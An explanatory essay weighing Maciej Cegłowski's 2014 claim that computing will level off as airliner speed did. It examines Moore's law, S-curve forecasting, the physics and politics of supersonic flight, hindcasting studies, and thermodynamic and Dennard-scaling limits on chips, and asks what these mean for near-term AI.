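# Will computing progress stall, and does that rule out near-term artificial intelligence?

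## The claim that computing will level off

The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown exponentially since the 1960s, mainly because manufacturers have fit more and more transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's work) onto a piece of silicon. This growth must end eventually. Writers on the future of computing disagree about when, how much computing power there will be by then, and whether that will be enough for artificial intelligence (AI) that matches human abilities.

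In *Web Design*, a September 2014 talk published on his website Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued that computing had reached the point at which aviation leveled off. Airliners went from about 170 km/h in the 1920s to nearly 1,000 km/h in the 1950s, and an engineer in 1965 had good reason to expect routine supersonic travel. Yet the most advanced airliner of 2014 flew slightly slower than its 1950s predecessor. Cegłowski also ridiculed the fear of AI later in the talk, but it is not obvious how far his claim about computing supports that view.

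### Moore's law

Cegłowski had in mind the growth described by Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At this pace, a chip line that starts at 1,000 transistors reaches 32,000 after ten years and about a million after twenty.

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, based his forecast on a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) plotted the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, rather than chip speed. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also raises the proportion of faulty chips, so at any date there is a number that minimizes the cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore expected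 it to double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, slowed his forecast after breaking down the roughly 65,000-fold rise in complexity since 1959. Chips had grown about 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed about 32 times more into a given area. Together these made a factor of 640, which left a factor of about 100 for design that wasted less of the surface. He judged that better design could add at most another factor of four, so the doubling time would stretch from one year to about two. Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, a speech to chip engineers, recalled that he got the new slope nearly right, though the change came at once rather than after the few years' delay he had expected.

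### The argument as a set of premises

Cegłowski never laid his case out formally, but it comes apart into steps:

1. Computing power has grown exponentially since the invention of the transistor.
2. Exponential growth always runs into physical barriers.
3. Each doubling of the transistors on a chip raises the cost of production.
4. Devices become "good enough", so few buyers will pay for the next step.
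5. Therefore the growth ends, and it ends where the next step stops being worth its price, which may be well short of the physical limit.

He added that putting everything online causes social harm, much as supersonic aircraft caused noise. That harm would make computing level off sooner, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

Cegłowski's example of the barrier was clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Around 2005 Intel gave up on a 7 GHz chip that produced 150 watts of heat and began to put several slower processors ("cores") on each chip instead. His evidence for "good enough" was that customers were moving from desktops to laptops to phones and did not mind that each was less powerful than the last. He said Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor, just as Boeing could build an airliner that flew at three times the speed of sound, but neither would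 bother. He therefore forecast that the Internet of 2060 would look "recognizably the same as the Internet today".

Exponential growth in computing will almost certainly meet a barrier eventually. Moore said in 2003 that no physical quantity can grow exponentially for ever. But he also listed barriers that he had expected and the industry had passed. He once thought that chip features would never get much smaller than one micrometre, and later a quarter of a micrometre, but by 2003 factories were producing chips with features of 0.09 micrometres. We can therefore infer almost nothing about when growth will stop from the premise that it eventually will.

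The cost premise confuses the cost of a factory with the cost of a transistor. Cegłowski was right that Intel kept having to build new factories, each more expensive than the last, but the cost of each transistor fell. Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling of the transistor count "with minimal rise in cost". By Moore's figures, the industry's revenue rose 80-fold over about 35 years while the number of transistors it shipped each year rose 300 million-fold, so the average price of a transistor fell by a factor of several million. Growth continued despite the expensive factories because buyers bought vastly more transistors as the price fell.

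The plateau argument therefore works only if that demand fails, and it relies almost entirely on the claim that computers are already "good enough". I think this is the weakest part of the talk, or at least the most dated. Cegłowski's evidence concerned people who take pictures, make calls and browse the web.

A phone owner can be content with last year's chip, but the companies that build AI have turned out to want a thousand times more computing power. Even the forecast for 2060 doesn't rule out large growth in computing, because web pages could look much as they did in 2014 while the data centres behind them do a million times as much work.

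### From a plateau to "no near-term AI"

The talk dismisses AI in a separate passage, mostly on the ground that researchers could barely simulate a worm, and gives no estimate of how much computing AI would need. A plateau would rule out near-term AI only if human-level AI needs more computing than will exist before the plateau. Otherwise, growth could stop for good after there was already enough computing for AI.

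Researchers measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They call the total that goes into an AI system its compute. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, and the program achieves 40% of that peak rate, the total is about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

A developer spends compute in two ways. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, over a huge body of examples, until its output is good. Running it means using the finished model, and each use costs a little more compute. If one answer takes 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, the same 10,000 chips can give 40,000 answers a second. (All these figures are round ones for illustration.)

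Training compute depends on more than the speed of each chip. If chips never improved again, a developer could still get ten times the compute by using ten times as many. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a doubling time of five to six months for the training compute of leading models between 2010 and 2024. That is at least a 16-fold rise over two years, compared with a doubling from Moore's law, so most of the growth must have come from more chips, longer runs and chips better suited to the work. A stall in chip progress would therefore not stop the growth of AI compute at once, which weakens Cegłowski's argument. But growth by buying more chips of the same kind raises costs in proportion, which supports his argument, since developers may run out of money before they reach physical limits.

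Even if computing progress stalls, whether that rules out near-term AI depends on when it stalls and how much compute AI needs. Suppose human-level AI took 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training run. A plateau after eight more doublings (256-fold) would leave too little compute, but a plateau after twelve (4,096-fold) would leave enough. Better methods can also reduce the amount needed in the meantime.

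Opponents of the sceptical view tend to look at AI directly rather than at chips. They cite measured progress and surveys of when AI researchers expect human-level machines. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. A plateau in computing would hardly matter if human-level AI arrived first. Sceptics can reply that AI progress so far has come with fast-rising compute, so a stall in compute might slow AI too.

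### Why an S-curve looks like an exponential

Both sides extrapolate curves, and the curves have an awkward property. In exponential growth, a quantity *y* grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

d*y*/d*t* = *ky*

An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts the same way, passes an inflection point where growth is fastest, and flattens towards a ceiling. The standard example is the logistic curve, which has a ceiling *L*:

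d*y*/d*t* = *k*(1 − *y*/*L*)*y*

The bracket lowers the relative growth rate as *y* increases. While *y* is tiny compared with *L*, the bracket is almost exactly 1, and the two equations are almost the same. When *y* reaches half of *L*, the relative growth rate has halved. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this slowing effect as an extra term, for something like overcrowding, that starts very small and comes to dominate.

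The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double with every step. At the pace of Moore's law, each step takes two years.

| Steps | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 24,681 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 91,294 |

After ten years of growth, the exponential and the curve with the higher ceiling have both reached 32, and the curve with the lower ceiling has reached 31. A measurement error of 3% would hide that difference, even though one ceiling is a hundred times higher than the other and the exponential has none.

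Fitting a curve by computer does not help much. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) reports a small simulation with slightly noisy data and a true ceiling of 1. When the data stopped at or before the inflection point, the software failed to find an answer. When the data covered 88% of the curve's rise, the estimates of the ceiling still ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, even though the software had been given the right type of curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs S-curves in which the brake on growth has no effect until the quantity is halfway to its ceiling. Before that point, different ceilings cannot be distinguished, even with perfect data. Heat may have been a brake of roughly this kind, since clock speeds climbed for decades before it stopped them.

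Sandberg and colleagues also found that forecasts from S-curves tend to put the bend too close to the present. Their main example is oil, where forecasters have repeatedly announced an imminent peak in world production since the 1950s while production kept rising. In a recent case from AI, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the length of task that AI models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, and put the inflection point in June 2025, eight months before their paper. They offered this curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a forecast, and said that data alone could not rule out either shape. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, replied that the next model released had already exceeded their curve. That is evidence against their particular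 curve, but it does not show that there is no bend.

Ge and colleagues' more durable point is that the gains from several technologies, each following an S-curve, can multiply into something that looks exponential, provided a new one takes off as the last one flattens. Alexander interprets the airspeed record the same way, as three or four generations of engine, after which nobody had enough reason to pay for another. On this view, the curve's past matters less than whether a successor technology exists and someone will pay for it.

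Alexander proposes a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, under which someone with no idea what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. In the usual form of the rule, a trend *T* years old has a *T*/(*T* + *s*) chance of surviving another *s* years. The rule is only as reliable as the choice of starting point. When Cegłowski gave his talk in 2014, Moore's law was 49 years old, which gives it even odds of lasting until 2063. Counting from Moore's revision in 1975 changes that date to 2053, and counting from the trouble with clock speeds in 2005 changes it to 2023.

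It is better to know what slows the growth. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* gives the example of an epidemic, which cannot infect more people than there are, so we can put an upper limit on its size without looking at the curve. For computing, the equivalent knowledge has to come from physics, costs and what buyers want. Cegłowski named constraints of this sort (heat, more expensive factories, satisfied customers), which makes his argument stronger than the mere observation that all exponentials end. But he did not estimate how strong these constraints were, so his argument is about as consistent with a plateau in 2015 as with one in 2055.

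## What happened to aircraft speed after 1970

The constraints on aircraft speed are easier to judge than those on computing, because the fuel, metal and public money needed to fly faster are visible, and because speeds levelled off long enough ago for the causes to be fairly clear.

The speeds below come from Cegłowski's talk on Idle Words, except for Concorde's, which comes from National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026).

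| Airliner | Entered service | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Junkers G-24 | 1925 | 170 |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 333 |
| Boeing Stratocruiser | 1949 | 480 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | nearly 1,000 |
| Concorde | 1976 | about 2,170 |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | about 900 |

Between the G-24 and the 707, speed rose nearly sixfold in 33 years, doubling about every 13 years. At that rate, the airliners of 2014 would have flown at about 20,000 km/h. Concorde was not far below the trend line, so an observer in 1976 could have believed that speeds were still rising at that rate. But Concorde had no successor, and after it retired in 2003, the fastest scheduled flight across the Atlantic was no faster than a 707.

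Engineers knew how to build faster aircraft. In July 1976 an American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft reached about 3,530 km/h, which is still the official record for a crewed jet. Boeing planned a supersonic airliner, the 2707, that would fly at about 2,900 km/h. According to Cegłowski, Boeing's best engineers worked on the 2707 while its "B team" designed the 747 as a stopgap that was expected to end up carrying freight.

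### Why speed became expensive

In level flight at a steady speed, the wings' lift equals the aircraft's weight, and the engines' thrust equals the drag. The ratio of lift to drag is therefore the number of tonnes of aircraft that one tonne of thrust can keep in the air.

The lift-to-drag ratio gets much worse near the speed of sound (Mach 1), about 1,060 km/h in the cold air at cruising altitude. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it goes supersonic before the aircraft does. Shock waves form there and add a new kind of drag, which climbs steeply from about Mach 0.85 on a typical swept-wing airliner. That is why jets designed fifty years apart cruise at nearly the same speed. The shock waves persist beyond Mach 1, and Concorde at Mach 2 had a lift-to-drag ratio of about 7, compared with about 17 for an early 747.

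How much this matters for fuel follows from a short calculation. An aircraft burns fuel in proportion to its thrust, and the thrust it needs is its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. Summing the fuel burned as the aircraft gets lighter gives the Breguet range equation:

*R* = (*V*/*c*) × (*L*/*D*) × ln(*W*<sub>0</sub>/*W*<sub>1</sub>)

Here *R* is the distance flown, *V* the speed, *c* the weight of fuel the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust, *L*/*D* the lift-to-drag ratio, and *W*<sub>0</sub> and *W*<sub>1</sub> the aircraft's weight before and after the flight. The table applies the equation to a 6,000 km flight, a little longer than London to New York, with round figures for both aircraft.

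| | Concorde | Early Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, *V* (km/h) | 2,150 | 900 |
| Fuel per hour per unit of thrust, *c* | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7 | 17 |
| (*V*/*c*) × (*L*/*D*) (km) | 12,500 | 23,500 |
| Fuel as a share of take-off weight | 38% | 22.5% |
| Take-off weight per seat (tonnes) | 1.85 | 0.9 |
| Fuel per seat (tonnes) | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Concorde used about three and a half times as much fuel per seat as the 747, because of its lift-to-drag ratio and its weight per seat rather than its engines. The engines burned nearly twice as much fuel for the same thrust, but Concorde flew 2.4 times as fast, so its *V*/*c* was about 30% higher. Its lower lift-to-drag ratio far more than cancelled that advantage. Fuel also took up so much of the weight that little was left for passengers, so its weight per seat was twice the 747's. The calculation leaves out the climb, the reserves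 and the slow stretches near land, which hurt Concorde more than the 747, so the true gap may have been wider.

Speed also heats the aircraft. Air that comes to rest against the nose or the front edge of a wing reaches the temperature

*T*<sub>0</sub> = *T*(1 + 0.2*M*²)

where *T* is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and *M* is the Mach number. At cruising altitude *T* is about 217 K, or −56 °C. For a 747 at Mach 0.85 the formula gives −25 °C, so the aircraft stays cold. At Mach 2.2 it gives 153 °C, and at Mach 3 it gives 333 °C.

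Ordinary aircraft aluminium slowly loses strength when heated, and even the special alloy in Concorde could withstand only about 130 °C for long periods. Concorde's designers first aimed for Mach 2.2 but settled for slightly over Mach 2, where the formula gives about 120 °C. National Geographic recounts that Bob van der Linden, a museum curator who rode on the last flight, noticed that the windows were warm. Aluminium cannot withstand the heat at Mach 3, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium, which was expensive and hard to work. Flying faster therefore became abruptly more expensive at Mach 1 because of drag, and again somewhere above Mach 2 because of heat.

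### Booms, budgets and the ban

A supersonic aircraft outruns the pressure waves it makes, and they pile up into a cone-shaped shock wave. This sweeps the ground along the whole route, not only where the aircraft passes Mach 1. The physicist William Shurcliff, who led the American campaign against supersonic airliners, estimated in 1970 that the affected strip of ground was 40 to 60 miles wide. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* puts the pressure rise from Concorde at about 0.1% of normal air pressure, which is roughly the push of a 30 mph gust, applied in a fraction of a second to every wall and window of a house.

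In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, tested whether people would get used to sonic booms. For six months it subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day, starting at seven in the morning. It received more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and more than 5,000 damage claims. Residents became less tolerant of the noise during the test. A University of Chicago survey found that the share who could live with eight booms a day fell from 91% near the start to 73% at the end, a figure the FAA presented as good news. The share who felt more than a little annoyed rose from 37% to 56%.

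Shurcliff's league had only about 230 members by June 1967, three months after he founded it. Environmental groups later joined, as did economists who doubted the aircraft would ever pay for itself. Atmospheric scientists warned that its exhaust could damage the ozone layer. Congress stopped funding the Boeing 2707 in 1971, before Boeing finished a prototype. Two years later the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over US soil.

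Concorde survived because the British and French governments paid for it. In 1962 they expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million, but it had cost more than £1 billion by the time passenger service began in 1976. The manufacturers built 20 aircraft, including prototypes, and only 14 flew for airlines. Boeing built more than 1,500 of its stopgap, the subsonic 747. Concorde's only lasting operators were British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time.

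The ban on overland supersonic flight does not fully explain why airliners stopped getting faster. It came two years after the Boeing 2707 was cancelled, and it did not apply over the Atlantic, where Concorde flew at full speed and halved the journey time but still had no successor. The ban did, however, close most overland routes in the largest air travel market, which left fewer aircraft to share the development cost. High costs alone might have prevented a successor, at least at Concorde's level of technology. The noise rules made it much harder to find out whether larger production runs would have lowered those costs.

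### What improved instead

In *We need to go beyond the web*, a 2015 reply to Cegłowski, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire observed that the market chose slower, safer and cheaper flights. By his figures, real fares had halved over a few decades, and there were about twice as many flights as in the 1970s. He gave no source for either number, but better-documented measures also show that aviation kept improving.

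*Fuel Efficiency Trends for New Commercial Jet Aircraft* (Kharina and Rutherford, 2015) found that the average new jet of 2014 burned about 45% less fuel than that of 1968 for the same transport work, a gain of 1.3% a year. Safety improved far more. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) put the risk of death at one in 350,000 boardings for 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million for 2018–2022. By this measure flying became about 39 times safer, with safety doubling roughly every nine years, compared with every 13 years for speed between the G-24 and the 707.

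Cegłowski discussed spaceflight alongside aircraft, but the plateau in spaceflight ended. Jones (2018), in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, found that putting a kilogram into orbit cost about $18,500 on average from 1970 to 2000, with no clear downward trend. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket then brought the advertised price down to about $2,700. In 2014 Cegłowski pointed out that the United States had to ask Russia to carry its astronauts, but six years later SpaceX was carrying them. A plateau caused by high costs can end without any change in the physics, as this one did when SpaceX found a cheaper way to build rockets and, later, to reuse them.

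### Supersonic flight in 2026

Several groups are now trying to do the same for fast aircraft. NASA is testing the X-59, an experimental jet whose long nose and unusual shape keep its shock waves from merging into a loud boom. It first flew in October 2025 and passed Mach 1 on June 5, 2026 (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026). A week later it reached its target speed and altitude (Cameron, *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*, 2026). By late October it had flown 40 times since its first flight and reached Mach 1.53 (AVweb, *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida*, 2026). NASA still has to measure the noise on the ground, then fly the jet over selected communities and ask people what they think of the sound.

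The FAA did not wait for their answers before proposing, in July 2026, to replace the overland speed limit with a noise limit. An executive order of June 2025 had required it to repeal the overland ban within 180 days. Under the proposal, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it in *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, a civil aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over land if the operator showed that its boom would raise the pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Popular Science's figure for Concorde works out at about 2 pounds per square foot, about 18 times the proposed limit.

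One way to comply is to use Mach cutoff. Sound travels at about 295 metres a second in the cold air at cruising altitude and about 340 near the ground. A shock wave bends upwards as it descends into warmer air, and if the aircraft is flying slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the wave turns back before reaching the ground. In still air, that allows a speed of about Mach 1.15, or 1,225 km/h. Favourable winds and temperatures can raise this limit somewhat. The rule would therefore permit overland flights only about a third faster than today's, unless designers can make the boom much weaker.

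The ban is still in force. Public comments on the proposed rule closed on August 17, and the FAA plans a second rule on noise at take-off and landing. It aims to complete both by mid-2027, according to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). A bill that would force the FAA to lift the ban passed the House of Representatives in March 2026 and a Senate committee in July. The United Nations aviation agency does not expect to finish an international standard until about 2031, so for some years a quiet enough aircraft might be allowed to fly supersonic over the United States but not over Germany.

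The leading candidate to use the new rule is Overture, an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers that the American company Boom Supersonic plans to build. Its design speed is Mach 1.7, which is slower than Concorde and would heat the nose to only about 69 °C by the formula above. Boom has flown a small demonstrator without an audible boom at the ground, but it has not yet flown an Overture or a complete engine for one. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) describes the first run of the engine's core, on November 21, 2026, which worked on the second attempt. Boom had to design the engine itself after Rolls-Royce left the project and the other large engine makers declined.

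Boom's Overture airliner was officially due in 2029. In March, Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, one of Boom's main prospective customers, put the chance of Overture ever entering service at 50–50, and in October he said it would take longer than planned, according to Spider's Web's *Concorde nie doczeka się duchowego następcy. Będzie turbina dla centrów danych* (2026). The airlines' agreements with Boom are conditional. TecnoAndroid's *Boom Supersonic, United dubita del debutto di Overture nel 2029* (2026) reports that the factory Boom built for the airliner in 2024 is largely idle.

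Boom plans to sell its engine core first inside a 42-megawatt gas turbine that generates electricity for AI data centres, and to spend the income on its airliner. The turbine business has troubles too: a customer for 29 turbines, worth $1.25 billion, withdrew in September. Still, Boom's reliance on demand for computing to fund a supersonic airliner complicates Cegłowski's comparison.

### Where the comparison with computing breaks down

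Clock speed, which stalled around 2005, is the only measure of computing progress that closely resembles aircraft speed. AI developers care more about the number of operations a dollar buys, which is more like the cost of carrying a passenger one kilometre. That cost kept falling after 1970.

Aviation's record helps the sceptics less than they might hope, but it does not refute them, because the measures other than speed improved slowly. Fares fell by half in several decades, and fuel use fell by 45% in 46 years. Annual airline passengers rose from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.4 billion in 2019, a factor of 14. Something that doubles every two years grows that much in less than eight. If the price of computing fell only as fast as air fares did, anyone waiting for a thousandfold improvement would call it a plateau. Cegłowski himself said that hardware would go on improving "along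 other dimensions", such as battery life. An objection to his argument therefore has to show, by measurement rather than analogy, that operations per dollar have kept improving quickly.

The two cases differ most in demand. A traveller's gain from speed is limited because flying is only part of the trip. Lemire gave the example of his own journey to Europe, which took seven hours in the air, an hour and a half at the airport and half an hour to get there. An aircraft twice as fast would cut the nine hours to five and a half, and even infinite speed would leave two. He would not pay much more for that, and he thought most people felt the same about faster computers. He agreed with Cegłowski in most of his reply. He worked on a modest laptop by choice and wrote that people wanted "cheap, power-conscious, maintenance-free computing".

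He did mention exceptions, including people doing numerical analysis, who were a small group in 2015. But training an AI model is numerical analysis on an enormous scale, and nothing obvious limits AI companies' demand for computing the way the two hours on the ground limited passengers' demand for speed. Their demand can still run out because of price, as demand for Concorde did. Plenty of people would have flown supersonic at the ordinary fare, but they would not pay for three and a half times the fuel. AI companies will likewise stop buying when the next tenfold increase in compute earns less than it costs, and no one can predict when that will happen from the history of aircraft.

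Lemire's more important observation was about how computers combine. The cloud, he wrote, consists of millions of shared processors, none of them impressive on its own. Two airliners flying at 900 km/h cannot get a passenger to New York at 1,800, but two processors can often finish a calculation in half the time. The condition is that the work can be split. If a share *s* of a program has to run in sequence, then *N* processors speed it up by a factor of

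1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

a relation known as Amdahl's law. With *s* at 1%, a thousand processors make the program only about 91 times faster, and no number of them can make it more than 100 times faster. A program of that kind behaves a little like a flight, with a fixed part that extra machines cannot shorten. AI training is far easier to divide, because most of it consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and many chips can work through different examples at once. They must then exchange their results, and Cegłowski was right to warn that moving data improves more slowly than calculating.

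So a stall in the speed of single processors need not stop AI the way a stall in cruising speed stopped the two-hour Atlantic crossing. But using more chips still costs more money, so the comparison with aircraft is a stronger warning about cost than about speed.

Lemire mainly disagreed with Cegłowski about whether people should want computing to stand still. He argued that schools and care for the elderly badly needed better technology, and that software was the cheapest way to provide it. He also thought programmers were not "within a factor of ten" of what they could do with the hardware they already had. He offered no measurement for this, but if he was even roughly right, software would keep improving for several years after hardware plateaued.

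### From one technology to many

One stalled technology is weak evidence of how often technologies stall, especially since Cegłowski chose aviation because it had stalled. A better method is hindcasting, in which researchers take many technologies, extend each one's trend using only data up to some past date, and check the forecasts against what happened next.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws of progress, using data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying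 the cost of aeroplanes. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. The errors were small at first but grew at an accelerating rate. The square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 2.5% for each further year of the forecast.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, asked how far one should trust such a forecast. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it falls by the same average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. In the simplest version, a forecaster who has seen *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead will make an error with variance

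*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from the shocks still to come. The second comes from having misjudged the average, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast.

Suppose a cost has fallen by 30% a year for 20 years, with shocks of about 20% (*K* = 0.2). The central forecast for ten years ahead is a 35-fold fall, with about a two-in-three chance that the true figure will be between 16-fold and 77-fold. For twenty years ahead, the range is about 350-fold to 4,400-fold. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for runs of good and bad years, which widens these ranges. When they tested the full model on 53 technologies, the actual forecast errors matched the predicted distribution well.

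Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against expecting a sudden plateau. A long-running fall in cost usually continues for the next decade, and the uncertainty about its pace is small compared with the fall itself. But Farmer and Lafond kept only the 53 of their 66 series that showed clear improvement. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it tends to exclude technologies that had stopped improving, which a sceptic would want to count. The model also assumes that the average rate of progress never changes, so it can allow for random slow periods but not for a barrier like the speed of sound. Finally, both studies concern unit costs, whereas Cegłowski's aviation example concerns the product's top performance, so neither can show how often a trend like airspeed ends.

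Nagy and colleagues found that production usually grew exponentially while costs fell. As long as that holds, Moore's law and Wright's law predict nearly the same thing, and the data cannot show which is right. Their predictions differ if buyers decide that computers are "good enough" and orders stop growing. Moore's law predicts that costs will keep falling at the same rate. Under Wright's law, costs fall with each doubling of total production, and each doubling would take longer than the last, so costs would fall more and more slowly.

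Concorde is an extreme example of production ending before costs could fall far. Only 20 were built, compared with about 1,500 Boeing 747s. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, a rate in line with Wright's findings for aircraft labour, the twentieth aircraft costs 38% as much as the first and the 1,500th costs less than 10%. If chips follow Wright's law, falling demand could stop their progress long before they reach a physical limit, as Cegłowski expected, but growing demand would keep costs falling until manufacturers reached that limit.

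## What physics allows

An AI chip of 2026 uses several million times as much energy as thermodynamics requires, but perhaps only a few hundred times as much as the best possible silicon transistors would. The thermodynamic minimum applies to any computer that erases information as it works, but a different kind of device could avoid some of the limits on silicon transistors.

### The Landauer limit

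In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases information. The engineer Michael Frank explains the reasoning in *Back to the Future* (2018). The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different past states can never lead to exactly the same present state. When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, the cell no longer shows whether it previously held 0 or 1. That information must still exist somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, as heat.

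The amount of heat follows from the definition of entropy. A system with *n* equally likely states has an entropy of *k* ln *n*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. Before the reset the cell has two possible states and an entropy of *k* ln 2. Afterwards it has one state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2, and at temperature *T* that takes an amount of heat

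*Q* = *kT* ln 2

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, this comes to 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012, according to the chip researcher Igor Markov's review *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014). Cooling the computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed. A colder chip releases less heat per bit, but even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy pumping that heat into the warm room to cancel the saving.

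The limit assumes that the computer reuses its memory. A machine with an endless supply of blank memory would never have to erase anything. But blank memory takes energy to prepare, as Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) point out in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*. They call limits on this scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

### A current chip against the limit

The energy a chip uses per operation can be calculated from published specifications by dividing its power by its speed. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, gives peak speeds for its Rubin chip at several precisions (the number of bits used to encode each number). NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per chip in its benchmarks, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives about the same figure.

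| Precision | Peak operations per second | Joules per operation | Multiple of *kT* ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 5.1 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 18 million |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 160 million |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 4.8 billion |

Real programs run below peak speed, so they use more energy per operation than this. A whole data centre also uses more, because it powers more than the chips. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these chips, which would draw 72 megawatts. Counting all 100 megawatts, the site would use 25 million times the limit per 4-bit operation.

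The last column overstates the gap, because one operation erases more than one bit. For example, 4 + 5 and 2 + 7 both equal 9, so the inputs can't be recovered from the answer alone. Adding two *N*-bit numbers produces roughly one *N*-bit number, which erases about *N* bits. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) puts the loss at *N* bits in an ideal design and *N* log *N* in a more realistic one. For 4-bit numbers that is 4 to 8 bits, so Rubin uses between 2 million and 4.5 million times the minimum.

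No ordinary transistor could work at the limit. A transistor holds its state behind an energy barrier, and heat makes electrons jump over a barrier of height *E* with a probability of about e<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup> at each attempt. If the barrier is only *kT* ln 2 high, that probability is one half. A chip with 100 billion transistors, each exposed to a billion possible heat errors a second, would suffer about 400 errors a second with a barrier of 40 *kT* and about one every two weeks with 60 *kT*. Reliability therefore raises the practical minimum nearly a hundredfold. The rest of the gap comes from how chips are built. In slides, Shankar (2023) at the SLAC laboratory attributes much of it to memory and moving data, since the transistors themselves are fairly efficient.

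### Switching power and the end of Dennard scaling

Each transistor and the wire attached to it store charge, and the amount they store per volt is their capacitance, *C*. To switch the transistor on, the power supply delivers an energy of *CV*², where *V* is the voltage. Half of that turns to heat on the way in and the other half when the transistor switches off again. If a chip completes *f* cycles a second and a fraction *α* of its circuits switch in each cycle, its switching power is

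*P* = *αCV*²*f*

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor. The table shows one generation, in which all lengths shrink by 30%. The right-hand column shows the same step with the voltage unchanged.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls too | Voltage stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
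| Capacitance of each | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Heat per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 |

For about thirty years chips followed the left-hand column, so every generation gave twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, for the same heat. Then voltages stopped falling. Five generations in the right-hand column would multiply the heat by 32. Manufacturers avoided this by giving up the gain in clock speed, and Markov dates the change to 2004, when Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor that needed awkward cooling. Even at a fixed clock speed, heat per unit of area rises by 40% a generation, so designers have to leave part of the chip, known as dark silicon, idle at any moment.

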